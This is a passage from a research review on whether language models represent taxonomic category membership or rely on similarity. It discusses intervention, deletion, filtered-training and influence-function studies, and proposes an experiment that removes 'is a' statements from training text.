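The rotation is necessary because the information may be spread across several numbers. Suppose the base vector is (1, 3), the source vector is (6, 4), and the model represents membership by half the difference between the two numbers, which is −1 for the base and 1 for the source. Half the sum, which is 2 for the base, represents something else. Replacing the base's half-difference with the source's while keeping the base's half-sum gives (3, 1). Both numbers in the base have changed and neither was copied from the source, but the base now has the source's value for membership.

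The swaps worked best at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma. They had little effect at the first noun, which makes sense because a model that reads from left to right cannot relate birds to robins until it reaches "robins". As a check, the researchers also trained swaps to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No". These always scored lower, so the search could not create just any effect it was trained to find.

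Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the search only on easy pairs (similar members and dissimilar non-members), which can be sorted by either membership or similarity. The swaps did much worse on hard pairs (dissimilar members and similar non-members) in every model and at every position. The researchers concluded that the search had relied on similarity.

They also trained it on all kinds of pairs, which should have pushed it towards membership. The table shows the best results with the human similarities:

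| Model | Model's own accuracy | Successful swaps, all pairs | Successful swaps, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

With the word-use similarities, the scores on hard pairs were only 0.03 to 0.05 lower than on all pairs. Rodriguez and colleagues take the drops to mean that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models.

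The first two columns suggest a more modest conclusion. A swap counts as successful only if the final answer agrees with the true taxonomy, so the model's mistakes count against it. The swaps' success rate on all pairs is almost the same as the model's accuracy, and the models make many of their mistakes on hard pairs. If half of the pairs were hard and a model got 97% of the easy ones right, an overall accuracy of 80% would mean 63% accuracy on the hard ones, which is how often swaps succeeded on hard pairs in Llama. A swap that faithfully transferred the model's judgement, errors included, would therefore show about the same drop on hard pairs. The search shows where that judgement is and that it affects the answer, but adds little evidence about how the judgement came to be graded.

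### Knowing a category without using it

A model may have learned that dogs are mammals and still fail to apply the fact. In 2023 Kanishka Misra and colleagues published COMPS, a set of paired sentences for testing what models have learned about the properties of things and whether they extend a category's properties to its members. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) reports that such work found models had learned explicit taxonomic facts but struggled with tasks that required using them.

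Qin and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. To test knowledge, they asked direct questions such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" about 276 true pairs. Each came with four false questions, which replaced the true category with another such as "vehicle" or "fruit". A model got credit only if it answered all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 3% of the time. Most of the models did well, whereas five years earlier BERT had produced completions such as "cars are trees". But Qin and colleagues picked the false categories at random from outside the true chain, and they never reversed a true pair, as in "Is a feline a cat?" A model could therefore pass by associating cats more with felines than with vehicles.

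To test whether models use the hierarchy, the researchers turned labelled photographs into written descriptions. They might describe a dog on a yellow surfboard, then ask whether there are any mammals in the scene. They recorded how often a model that had answered correctly about the dog also answered correctly about the canine, the mammal and the animal. Their strictest measure required correct answers at every level, including to questions whose correct answer was no.

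They ran both tests on seven pairs of models. In each pair, one model had learned only from text, and the other was the same model after further training on images. Both received only text in the tests. In most pairs the two did about equally well on the direct questions, but in all but one pair the version trained on images did better on the scenes. The word vectors were arranged in almost the same way in both models of a pair. After the whitening step that Park and colleagues use, the similarities between words correlated with distances in WordNet at 0.38 to 0.43 in every model, and the similarities in the two models of a pair correlated with each other at 0.95 or above.

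The better results on scenes therefore did not come from a better taxonomy. A symbolic system with a general rule would infer that a scene contains a mammal from the facts that it contains a dog and that dogs are mammals. A model that has both facts but fails to draw this conclusion has one of the gaps in inference that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted for networks.

Resemblance also seems to affect which facts a model uses. Qwen2.5-VL, which had trained on images, was more likely to answer the scene questions correctly if its vector for "dog" in the description was closer to its vector for "mammal" in the question than to those for the false categories. It also did better when the members of a category look alike, as horses and other equines do. An increase of 1 in visual similarity went with an increase of 0.52 in accuracy (standard error 0.19), compared with 0.23 (standard error 0.17) for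 the text-only version. Qin and colleagues treat the effect as specific to the model trained on images, but the two estimates are only about one standard error apart, so the difference could easily be chance. As the researchers say, these correlations don't show what causes the better answers.

### What changes with size and newer models

The best evidence on whether more capable models rely less on resemblance concerns everyday cause and effect, not taxonomies. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People often wrongly choose "warmer", although they have no trouble when the soup is on the stove. When Ali faces north and then turns around, people are also better at recognizing that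 Chicago is still to the north than that a painting is.

People chose the right ending 71% of the time. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose pattern of errors was closest to theirs, scored 61%, and its results across types of scenario correlated with theirs at 0.89. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, but their answers were less like people's, so in this task, at least, more accurate models can depart from the human pattern of errors. Both models are now behind the best available, and nobody seems to have tested their successors on Sloman's questions about invented properties of robins and penguins.

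Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside models for units that respond to the content of a scenario, such as soup or a painting, and for units that respond to its abstract structure. They found both, but disturbing the content units did more to reduce the models' resemblance to people. They conclude that models generalise in human-like ways because they match patterns. This explains the models' human-like behaviour, including their mistakes, but leaves open how DeepSeek-R1 avoids mistakes that people make.

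Size alone does not bring models steadily closer to the rule. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, along with two sizes of OLMo 3, on 199 links between a category and a feature, such as airplanes and "fast". (Some were stereotypes about nationality or gender, so the links are things people associate and not always facts.) They measured how close "fast" came to being the most probable next word after "Airplanes are" and after variations on it:

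| Variation | Expected effect on "fast" |
|---|---|
| Airplanes with strong engines are | more likely |
| Red airplanes are | about the same, or slightly less likely |
| Airplanes with broken engines are | less likely |
| Slow airplanes are | least likely |

Models of every size had trouble adjusting to context, especially when it weakened or contradicted the link. When the context should have strengthened the link, as with strong engines, larger models did worse. The smallest Pythia model made the feature more likely 82% of the time, but the largest did so only about half the time, no better than chance. Mun and colleagues suspect that the larger models have memorised the plain statement so well that no addition can strengthen it.

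On the red airplanes, the share of cases with the expected order rose from 71% in the smallest model to 96% in two of the larger ones. But a model passes if it scores "fast" at least about as high after "Airplanes are" as after "Red airplanes are", with no limit on how much lower the red airplanes may score. A model that didn't extend the feature to red airplanes at all would pass. The rise may therefore be a version of the effect Jönsson and Hampton found with uncomfortable handmade sofas, growing stronger in larger models. This need not be a mistake, because "Airplanes are fast" is a generalisation that allows exceptions, and some doubt about an unusual subgroup is reasonable.

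*Latent Taxonomies* offers a cleaner test because its taxonomy consists entirely of invented words. Eight things, with names such as "ruper", share properties in the pattern of a tree with three levels of branches. The researchers added sentences stating these properties to the ordinary training text of models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They also taught the models that one of the eight had an extra property, then measured how probable this property became for its closest neighbour. For comparison, they measured the probability of extra properties that belonged to things in other branches:

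$$\text{advantage}=\log p(\text{neighbour's property})-\text{average of }\log p(\text{distant properties})$$

The advantage was positive, so the property spread more within a branch than between branches. When the researchers left out the shared properties, the advantage disappeared. The advantage grew with the amount of ordinary text a model had read before meeting the taxonomy, and it shrank as models got larger. The researchers suggest that larger models memorise each fact quickly and so have less need to group things into categories.

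A weaker advantage does not necessarily mean worse reasoning, however. Extending a property from one member to its neighbour is a guess based on resemblance, not inheritance. The models had also read thousands of sentences about the neighbour, none of which gave it the extra property, and a good learner could take this as evidence that the neighbour lacks it. The experiment also has no words for the categories, so a model could not learn that a ruper is a kind of anything. *Latent Taxonomies* does show that shared properties are enough to make inferences follow the branches of a tree, so a model that behaves as though it had a taxonomy may have stored only the resemblances.

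The same study suggests that the hierarchies models learn may not be fixed. Two models with about a billion parameters learned one grouping in training, then received prompts that grouped the same things differently. Given enough examples, they extended new properties according to the grouping in the prompt rather than the one from training. People do something similar when they sort animals by habitat in one conversation and by ancestry in the next.

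### Is graded inference a failed rule or an approximate one?

A simple equation makes the competing explanations easier to compare. Let m be 1 if the second thing is a member of the category and 0 if it is not, and let s be the similarity between them. Suppose that

$$\log\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})}=c+\alpha m+\beta s$$

where c, α and β are constants. A model that applies inheritance exactly has a large α and a β of zero. A model that only compares things has an α of zero. Rodriguez and colleagues did not fit this equation, but their results suggest that both α and β are positive. That is also what they propose for people, as a hypothesis: membership decides whether a property passes down, and similarity decides how confidently. Sloman never asked about pairs such as birds and bats, so his results cannot confirm it. Murphy and colleagues favor a mixture as well, citing a 1997 study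 by Hampton in which stored associations and resemblance had separate effects on how fast people categorise things. One change to the task removed the effect of association, and a different change altered the effect of resemblance.

A positive β rules out an exact rule, because an exact rule would work equally well for robins and penguins. A sceptic might conclude that the model has no rule at all. But people's answers are also graded, so by that standard people have no rule either, and graded answers could not show that models lack something human thought has.

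Smolensky would interpret the same results as approximate rule-following, because the models in Rodriguez and colleagues' study fail where he expected, on non-members that resemble members. But symbolic links of varying strength could produce the same failures, and so could an exact rule that other factors interfere with.

The sceptic could also reply that a positive α might reflect a poor measure of similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues used similarities from outside the four models so that every model would answer the same questions. In a model's own vectors, penguins might be closer to birds than bees are, and similarity alone could then explain the positive α. Repeating the study with each model's own similarities would test this. If membership still mattered among pairs that are equally similar by the model's own measure, that would be strong evidence against the view that the models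 infer from similarity alone.

Another good test would be to reverse the study's questions, which all go from a category to a possible member. If all birds are daxable, all robins must be, but if all robins are daxable, other birds may not be. Similarity is symmetric, so a model that relied on it would be about equally confident in both directions. People do infer from one kind of bird to all birds, and find this fairly convincing when the kind is typical, so the questions should be about what must be true, not what is likely.

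Researchers could vary membership and resemblance independently by inventing an animal. They could describe a muffelet as small, striped and fond of nectar, and tell the model in one version that it is a kind of bird and in another that it is a kind of insect. If the model extended new properties of birds to the muffelet only when told it was a bird, however the animal was described, it would be using membership. If a more birdlike description then raised the model's confidence without changing its answer, membership and resemblance would have the separate roles that Rodriguez and colleagues suggest.

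None of this would distinguish Smolensky's approximate rule from an exact rule with interference. To do that, researchers would have to change the vectors. On Smolensky's account, reducing the overlap between a model's patterns for bees and birds, without changing anything that marks membership, should make the model less likely to give bees the properties of birds. If the model were following an exact stored link, the change should leave that link intact, though it might reduce the interference. The test would distinguish the two accounts most clearly if researchers could calculate from the vectors, before questioning the model, which members will fail to inherit their category's properties and by how much. A theory of interference would then have to explain why the size of the errors could be predicted from the patterns.

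This test is harder to interpret when models write out their reasoning before answering. If a model's answers about robins and penguins differed only until it wrote "penguins are birds", the later answers would show what it can infer from a written sentence. Smolensky assigns that kind of inference to the conscious rule interpreter, but his claim about approximation concerns the answers a model gives without writing anything down first.

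## Is text the source, and are co-occurrence counts enough?

A language model trained only on text must have learned any taxonomy it has from text. It is less clear how much of a taxonomy it has learned, because a model that completes "a crow is a" with "bird" may just be repeating a phrase. It is also unclear whether the model can learn a taxonomy from how often pairs of words occur together, or whether it needs richer evidence, such as word order and sentences like "an owl is a bird".

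### From words to pictures

Xu and colleagues tested whether a taxonomy learned from text works beyond text by joining two separately developed networks. One, DINOv2, turns an image into vectors and learned from images alone, without captions or class labels. The other was the language model Qwen3, in versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers froze both and trained only a small network between them, the projector, which converts DINOv2's vectors into the kind Qwen3 takes as input.

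The data were 17,336 photographs of 1,216 kinds of thing, which fall under 53 hypernyms. The projector learned from yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?" In the strictest version of the experiment, its training included no hypernyms. The researchers then showed the system new photographs and asked, for example, "Is there an animal in this image?" Neither DINOv2 nor the projector had been trained on anything that linked koalas to the word "animal", so that link had to come from the language model.

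The system answered these questions better than chance. When the researchers replaced the language model's trained weights with random ones, the score fell close to chance, although the system still learned to recognise koalas and other specific things very well. The score, macro F1, averages separate scores for "yes" and "no" questions, so a system gains little by always giving the more common answer. For mammals, the answer to 332 of the 481 test questions was "yes", but a system that always said "yes" would score only 41 out of 100.

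This is good evidence that a model can learn a connection between "koala" and "animal" from text alone and apply it to input without words. It also fits Qin and colleagues' finding that further training on images barely changes how a model's word vectors are arranged. But Xu and colleagues chose the incorrect hypernyms in their test at random, so a model could pass without representing which word is more general, as with Qin and colleagues' direct questions.

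### Kayaks labelled as crows

If the language model merely applies the rule "if crow, then bird", it should not matter what the crows look like. To test this, Xu and colleagues scrambled the labels before training the projector. In one version, they labeled photographs of kayaks "crow" and photographs of hummus "cardinal". In another, they swapped labels only within a category, so they labeled penguins "crow" and eagles "cardinal".

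Exchanging labels within categories made almost no difference, but scrambling them across categories reduced hypernym scores to about chance. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 behaved the same way. Xu and colleagues explain this by visual coherence, which they measured as the average cosine between DINOv2's vectors for the images in a category. It was 0.27 for the real categories and 0.12 for the scrambled ones. Even with the correct labels, the system did better on hypernyms whose members look alike. Its scores did not detectably depend on how well the language model answered written questions about the hypernym.

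These results count against a rule that works on any input. They are weaker evidence against a rule inside the language model, because that rule may never have received the right input. The projector is trained only to produce vectors that make the model answer "yes" to "Is there a crow?", and those vectors need not work like the word "crow" in other respects. When birds look alike, the projector can place all bird photographs near the model's vectors for birds, but when "birds" include kayaks and hummus, it has to learn each label separately and may find some other way to trigger the right answer. Researchers could check this by asking the model whether the kayak has a beak. If it answered yes, but answered no when asked whether the kayak is a bird, the rule itself would have failed.

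A smaller experiment by the same researchers suggests that a model can still connect words when they are paired with the wrong pictures, as long as the mismatch is consistent across a category. They swapped the labels of whole categories that were about equally coherent, such as birds and school supplies. On hypernyms it had not trained on, the model scored 51.5 with the swapped labels and 57.5 with the correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chance was 34.7.

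### Deleting the pairs

Turning to which part of the text matters, the most direct method is to delete some of it and train again. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, did this with word2vec and, unusually, included hypernyms. They used analogies such as "human is to primate as cat is to feline". The model solves one by calculating

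$$v_{\text{primate}}-v_{\text{human}}+v_{\text{cat}}$$

and looking for the word with the nearest vector, which should be "feline".

For each relation, they deleted every sentence that contained both words of a listed pair, such as "cat" and "feline". A harsher version deleted every sentence containing any two of the roughly 100 words used to test the relation. Since deletion also leaves fewer examples of each word, they trained further models on text in which two new sentences, each with one of the two words, replaced each deleted sentence. The table shows the results for animals and their hypernyms in a collection of web pages:

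| Training text | Correct word ranked first | Correct word in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9.6% | 41.1% |
| Listed pairs deleted | 8.4% | 37.5% |
| Listed pairs replaced | 7.8% | 38.4% |
| Any two test words deleted | 1.6% | 9.8% |
| Any two test words replaced | 4.4% | 29.3% |

Deleting the listed pairs did little harm. The harsher deletion lowered scores much more, but replacing the deleted sentences recovered more than half of the loss in the top-ten score. Much of the damage therefore came from having too few examples of the words rather than from losing their joint appearances. On Wikipedia, where scores were already higher, even the harsher deletion only reduced the share ranked first from 20.1% to 14.4%.

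The deleted sentences included any that said "a cat is a feline", so word2vec did not need that statement to connect the two words. This is weaker evidence about language models than it may seem, because the version of word2vec in these tests averages the words around a gap and ignores their order, so it could not have learned from the statement which word was the hypernym. Analogies are also an imperfect test of a relation. Chiang and colleagues mention earlier work in which choosing a near neighbour did almost as well on another set of analogies, and "feline" is a likely neighbour of "cat".

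Two later studies made similar deletions in the table of word counts instead of the text. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, blanked out the entries for pairs such as "king" and "queen" in a table from Wikipedia and found that the analogies still held almost as well. Karkada and colleagues removed all the entries for two months occurring together. The vectors for the months, excluding "May" (which is also a verb), still formed a circle in the right order. Neither study tests hypernymy, and both leave hierarchies for later work.

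### Why the deleted information returns

Karkada and colleagues explain the circle by a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects many words at once. For the months, it is the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often in winter and "beach" more often in summer. Suppose word i is most common at time t_i, and that its probability at time t is

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big[1+g(t-t_i)\big]$$

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If the words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

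$$P(i,j)=P(i)\,P(j)\,\big[1+K(t_i-t_j)\big]$$

K depends only on how far apart in the year the two words are. December and January are therefore connected both through their own entry in the table and through thousands of entries with words such as "ski". Removing the 144 entries between months leaves all the other entries in place.

The vectors must be short for this to work. Vectors with as many numbers as there are words could reproduce every blank in the table exactly. Shorter vectors can capture only the broad patterns, which fill in the blanks.

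A simple case shows how much they can restore. Suppose that half the words belong to winter and half to summer, and that every entry is +1 for two words from the same season and −1 for two from different seasons. One number per word, +1 for winter and −1 for summer, reproduces the whole table when the numbers are multiplied in pairs. If the entry for December and January is then set to zero and the best numbers are found again, the product for that pair is 0.84 with 10 words. With 100 words it is 0.98, so the deletion has almost no effect.

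Korchinski and colleagues give a similar argument for analogies. In their model, each word has d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and every combination exists, so there are 2^d words. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. The important eigenvalues of the PMI table grow in proportion to 2^d. But deleting all pairs that differ only in one chosen attribute shifts these eigenvalues by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of 2^d. With 8 attributes, there are 256 words, and the deletion affects 256 of the table's 65,536 entries.

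Karkada and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by removing the months' own entries. They could still recover the months' order from a few strongly seasonal words, but not from the numbers "one" to "seventeen", which have no season.

The argument should carry over to broad categories. Being an animal affects whether a word appears near "eat", "wild", "fur" and many others, so these shared contexts would still link "owl" to "animal" even if the two words never appeared together. Narrow categories have fewer such contexts, because few words distinguish a finch from other small birds. Deleting direct evidence should therefore affect narrow categories more than broad ones. But K is symmetric, like the counts themselves, so a latent variable cannot explain why "bird" is the hypernym of "owl" rather than the reverse.

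*Latent Taxonomies* offers some evidence that language models, too, can group things through shared contexts. In its experiments, each stretch of invented text about one level of the tree named all eight things in randomly ordered sentences, so the closeness of names in the text gave no clue to the tree. Close relatives stood out because they appeared in sentences with the same properties. No sentence named a category, so the models formed the groups without any "is a" statements. But properties and things still occurred together in the text, so the experiment doesn't show that the models needed more than pair counts.

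### Filtering the text of a language model

Researchers have studied grammar and facts with filtered-corpus training, in which they delete every sentence that contains a certain kind of evidence, train a new language model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on the complete text. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used this method with up to 5.6 billion tokens and found quite different results for grammar and facts.

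In grammar, deleting the evidence from the training text usually mattered. One test concerned words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative. Standard English allows "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". The largest model preferred the correct sentence 86% of the time after training on the complete text. When it was trained on text without the sentences that used such words properly, it did so 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

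For facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both names, and sentences that mentioned only one unless that name was very common. Accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% in a general collection of texts and from 20.5% to 17.3% in Wikipedia. An answer counted as correct only if the model ranked it first in three different phrasings, so this was not ordinary guessing. Some sentences may have escaped the filter because they used another form of a name. Other researchers cited by Sindlinger and colleagues have suggested that a model may also do well by favouring common answers or by transferring what it has learned from related facts.

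The small net drop also hides larger changes. The model trained on the filtered Wikipedia text failed on 261 facts that the other model had learned, but it got some facts right that the other model had missed. For example, with "Warsaw" largely gone from the text, the model was less likely to give it as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Anyone who filters statements about owls should therefore also check the answers about other birds.

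### Tracing an answer to its sentences

Filtering requires researchers to decide in advance which sentences matter. Influence functions work in the other direction, starting from a model's answer and estimating which training sentences supported it. The calculation uses gradients, which record how the error on a sentence changes as each weight changes:

$$I(z,q)=g_q^{T}\,H^{-1}g_z$$

where g_z is the gradient for the training sentence z, g_q is the gradient for the test question q, and H describes how sharply the training error curves around the current weights. Suppose there are only two weights and H has no effect. If the question's gradient is (1, 0), a sentence with the gradient (2, 1) has an influence of 2, because learning it also reduces the error on the question. A sentence with the gradient (0, 3) has an influence of zero, however much the model learns from it.

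The score estimates the effect of retraining the model without the sentence. But neural networks violate the assumptions behind the formula, and H is too large to calculate exactly, so Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked the scores by retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, took the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest, and trained new models without those 60,000.

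Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length with equally common words. This held for every pattern and for all five starting models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences that shared many words with the test lowered accuracy less. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on other patterns by only 0.3. The influential sentences often had part of the relevant grammatical structure, so the models had learned from incomplete examples.

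This makes it plausible, but not safe to assume, that a language model could learn "owls are birds" from sentences that do not say so. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added invented words to the training text of a small model, up to 100 times each. The model learned when the added sentences were identical to the test sentences. It failed on some patterns when the other words were different, and rarely succeeded when the structure was different too. The training text had only 16 million words, so a larger model might do better. An invented word also lacks the thousands of other contexts that support "owl", though a new animal that has been mentioned only a few times may lack them too.

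Influence functions are also less reliable for facts than for grammar. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model, only 19% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. The sentences with one name may have helped by making one answer more probable in general, but the ranking alone cannot establish that. Likewise, a high-ranking sentence about birds might support the relation "an owl is a bird" or just make "bird" a more likely answer in general.

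### An experiment on "is a" statements

No published study seems to have deleted explicit "is a" statements from a language model's training text and then trained it again. The existing methods would allow it. One could train a model on ordinary text and compare it with models trained on altered versions, changing only the sentences about animals:

| Version | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
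| Statements deleted | "owls are birds", "owls and other birds" | ordinary sentences that mention owls and birds |
| Matched deletion | equally many ordinary sentences that mention both | the statements |
| All joint mentions deleted | every sentence that mentions both | the separate contexts of "owl" and "bird" |
| Words shuffled within sentences | word order, and with it the statements | counts of which words share a sentence |

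If deleting the statements did more harm than the matched deletion, their meaning would matter as well as the co-occurrence of the two words. The shuffled version tests whether co-occurrence counts are enough. In it, "owl" and "bird" would appear in the same sentences as often as before, but a model could not learn from "owls are birds" which word is more general.

The filter would have to catch far more than Hearst's six phrasings. "The owl, a nocturnal bird, hunts mice" also states the relation, as do dictionary entries, plurals and many lists. People should check a sample of the remaining text. If deletions make a word rarer, the researchers should add new sentences containing that word but not the other word in the pair, as in Chiang and colleagues' study. They would also need several training runs, because a small difference between two models could be due to their random starting weights.

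Because the relation is transitive, a model can infer the deleted statement that owls are birds if the text still says that owls are raptors and raptors are birds. The filter must also remove these intermediate links, ideally throughout the animal branch. Statements about tools, vehicles and furniture should stay, because a model that had never encountered "is a kind of" could fail simply because it didn't understand the question. Keeping them would also show whether a model can learn the direction of the relation from one part of the taxonomy and apply it to another.

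The tests should measure grouping ("Is an owl a bird or a vehicle?"), direction ("Is every bird an owl?") and the inheritance of invented properties separately. Cao and colleagues suggest that a difference in context might be enough to identify a direct hypernym but not a distant one. If so, deleting statements should most weaken distant links, such as the one between "owl" and "organism". The latent-variable argument implies the opposite, that narrow categories should be affected most, so the experiment could also show which effect is stronger.

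### Instruction tuning

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on examples of instructions and good responses. This instruction tuning could teach the model about categories, since the examples may include questions such as "Is a tomato a fruit?" The examples are also text, so they don't change whether text is the source. But they make it harder to tell which text matters, because a few thousand direct questions could replace statements that an experimenter had removed. Some developers also use people's ratings of the model's answers, which add judgements from outside the training text.

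Instruction tuning is not needed for the basic structure. The Pythia models in He and colleagues' study developed readable categories without it, and *Latent Taxonomies* produced its groups by next-word prediction alone. That paper remarks in passing, citing earlier work, that models acquire most of their knowledge of meaning before tuning. The behavioural evidence is less clear, because all four models that Rodriguez and colleagues questioned about daxable birds had been instruction-tuned. Tuning may have taught them to apply the hierarchy more consistently, or only to answer "yes" and "no" in the expected way. Asking each model the same questions before and after tuning, and changing the same internal vectors in both versions, would help to distinguish these possibilities.
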